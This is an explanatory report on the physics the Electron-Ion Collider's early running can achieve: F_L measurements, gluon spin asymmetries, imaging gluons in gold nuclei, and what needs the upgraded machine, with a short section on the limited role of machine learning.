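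At x = 0.005 and Q² = 5 GeV², with 10 GeV electrons, y is 0.10 for 250 GeV protons and 0.19 for 130 GeV protons. The factor multiplying F_L rises from 0.0055 to 0.0224. Because the difference is 0.017, an error in either cross-section produces an error about 60 times as large in F_L. Adding a run with 5 GeV electrons and 130 GeV protons would raise y to 0.38 and the factor to 0.107, making the difference between the highest and lowest factors about six times as large. In projections by Jiménez-López and colleagues, adding this third energy typically cuts the error on F_L to between 10 and 20 percent of its previous size. The collider could run at these energies, but the plan doesn't include such a run.

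None of these measurements shows directly how much of the proton's mass comes from gluons. The best process for measuring that is producing a heavy quark and its antiquark with barely enough energy to make them, which happens too rarely at the early luminosities.

### The gluons' share of the spin

For the spin question, physicists will determine the quarks' polarization by flipping the spins of one beam and measuring the relative difference in collision rate, called an asymmetry. Gluons pass some of their polarization to the quark pairs they produce, so physicists can infer the gluons' polarization from how the quarks' polarization changes with Q².

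Abbott and colleagues simulated these asymmetries and added them to a fit by JAM, a collaboration that combines data from many experiments. The simulated data substantially reduced the uncertainty on the proton's spin structure at low x, where there are no measurements yet. However, they did not project a figure for ΔG, the gluons' contribution to the proton's spin.

The number of collisions limits this measurement. With both beams 70 percent polarized, a million collisions give a statistical error of 0.002 on an asymmetry, enough to measure an asymmetry of 0.01 with 20 percent precision. With the same number of collisions, an asymmetry of 0.002 would be indistinguishable from zero, and measuring it equally precisely would take 26 million. Asymmetries tend to be small at low x, and Abbott and colleagues expect measurements of asymmetries below about 0.001, where the gluon contribution matters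 most, to remain limited by statistics.

Some of the proton running will go to other studies, which need the protons' spins to point sideways. In a separate projection for sea quarks, Abbott and colleagues used half of the planned proton luminosity and simulated collisions in which ePIC identifies a pion or kaon. The uncertainties fell for all types of sea quark, including strange quarks, whose spins are among the least known today. But the fit also included 10 fb⁻¹ of other simulated EIC data, nearly three times all the proton data in the early plan, so the final uncertainties are probably smaller than the first years of running can achieve.

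### Gluons inside a gold nucleus

An electron can scatter off a gold nucleus and produce a φ meson, made of a strange quark and its antiquark, without breaking the nucleus. The rate peaks and dips with the momentum the nucleus receives, like the bright and dark rings that light makes after passing through a small hole. Physicists can calculate from this pattern how the gluons are spread across the nucleus.

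For a uniform sphere of radius R, the dips occur where tan z = z, with z = qR/ħ. The first two solutions are z = 4.49 and 7.73. A gold nucleus has a radius of about 6.4 femtometers, which puts the first two dips at roughly 140 and 240 MeV/c. The error on the scattered electron's momentum makes q uncertain by 25 to 50 MeV/c, enough to fill in the narrow dips.

In *Projective imaging of high-energy nuclei through coherent exclusive vector meson production*, Kesler, Sheikh and colleagues (2025) found a way around this. The electron's paths before and after the collision define a plane, and the momentum error mostly affects the part of q in this plane. The part perpendicular to the plane depends on the electron's direction, which ePIC measures much better. They therefore kept only events with q within 15 degrees of the perpendicular. This removed five sixths of the events, but the dips reappeared.

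They tested the method on a formula with added blurring. Abbott and colleagues then applied it to simulated φ mesons decaying into two kaons, using Geant4 and ePIC's reconstruction software. The reconstructed pattern closely followed the true one, and the resulting gluon profile was much more precise than one STAR obtained at RHIC from a different process.

This result depends on removing events in which the nucleus breaks up, which outnumber the signal over most of the range and fill in the dips. According to *Physics Perspectives with the ePIC Far-Forward and Far-Backward detectors* (2024), detectors along the beam line can reject about 99 percent of these events, leaving more signal than background near the first dip. In a study of a heavier meson, Kesler and colleagues estimated that seeing the second and third dips would require ten times better rejection, which they thought might be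 impossible with the detector design at the time. They suggest separating the remaining background statistically, using the directions of the meson's decay products, but have not yet simulated this. The method also needs electrons with spins perpendicular to the beam, and the early plan lists only electrons with spins along it.

### What needs the full machine

To make a detailed image of the proton, physicists have to sort rare events by several quantities at once. A process with a cross-section of 1,000 femtobarns would give 2,500 events in the 275 GeV proton run. Dividing each of four quantities into five intervals makes 625 groups, which would average four events each, with a statistical error of 50 percent. With 100 fb⁻¹, each group would average 160 events, with an error of 8 percent. Collecting that much data would take 40 years at 2.5 fb⁻¹ a year, or ten years at the 10 fb⁻¹ a year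 that Abbott and colleagues expect from the full machine.

The search for gluon saturation needs more energy. Collisions between 9 GeV electrons and gold reach about 60 GeV per nucleon, and 18 GeV electrons would raise this to about 90. At the same Q² and y, physicists could then reach x values about 2.3 times lower. For protons, Abbott and colleagues put the shortfall in x at roughly a factor of four, but doubling the electron energy accounts for only a factor of two.

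The early gold data will still reach x of about 0.001, ten times lower than earlier experiments of this kind on nuclei. They may contain hints of saturation, such as a shortage of hadron pairs flying off back to back. Abbott and colleagues could see this shortage in simulations with 1 fb⁻¹ of data, though they did not use the full detector simulation. They conclude that firm evidence requires 18 GeV electrons.

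If none of the upgrades were funded, physicists would keep most of the improvement in quark and gluon distributions at x above 0.1, where Jiménez-López and colleagues found the early data almost as good as the full program's. They would lose the detailed images, the best measurements of gluon spin at low x, and probably a clear answer about saturation. They would also lose collisions in which the electron turns into a neutrino, which help distinguish types of quark. Even without 18 GeV electrons, larger electron bunches and a proton cooler would recover much of the program, but not the search for saturation. Raising the energy alone would do little for imaging, because the electron current has to fall at 18 GeV.

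Abbott and colleagues had reasons to make both the early science and the upgrades look valuable. The two laboratories wanted the report partly for the CD-2 and CD-3 approvals, and the editors said they aimed to present good early science "without undermining the importance of achieving full EIC capabilities". In *Comments on the first draft of the ePIC Early Science Report*, the physicist Thomas Ullrich (2026) complained of overselling and asked for a table rating each measurement's impact year by year. The final version has a frank section on limitations but no such table.

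### How much depends on machine learning

The projections for the quark and gluon distributions, the proton's spin and the φ mesons use established fitting methods, a geometric selection of events and, where they include a full detector simulation, Geant4. They do not depend on the machine-learning tools that physicists are developing for the EIC.

Abbott and colleagues mention machine learning for only two other measurements. In one, the electron knocks a photon out of a proton that stays whole, and they fitted the results with a set of neural networks, which avoids assuming a particular shape for the curve. In the other, they used decision trees to pick out particles containing charm quarks.

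The luminosity estimates include no stated gain from automatic tuning either. If better tuning or fault detection raised uptime from 80 to 85 percent, physicists would get about 6 percent more data.

Machine learning could make a larger difference to the measurement of α_s. Jiménez-López and colleagues expect physicists to rely on the scattered electron alone at first, which gives poor values of x at small y. When the team let the independent errors grow as 1/y below y = 0.1, the error on α_s obtained with two beam energies rose from 0.0008 to 0.0015. A neural network that also used the proton's debris might avoid much of that increase. But physicists would first have to understand how ePIC responds to hadrons, as they would for the conventional formulas that use the debris.
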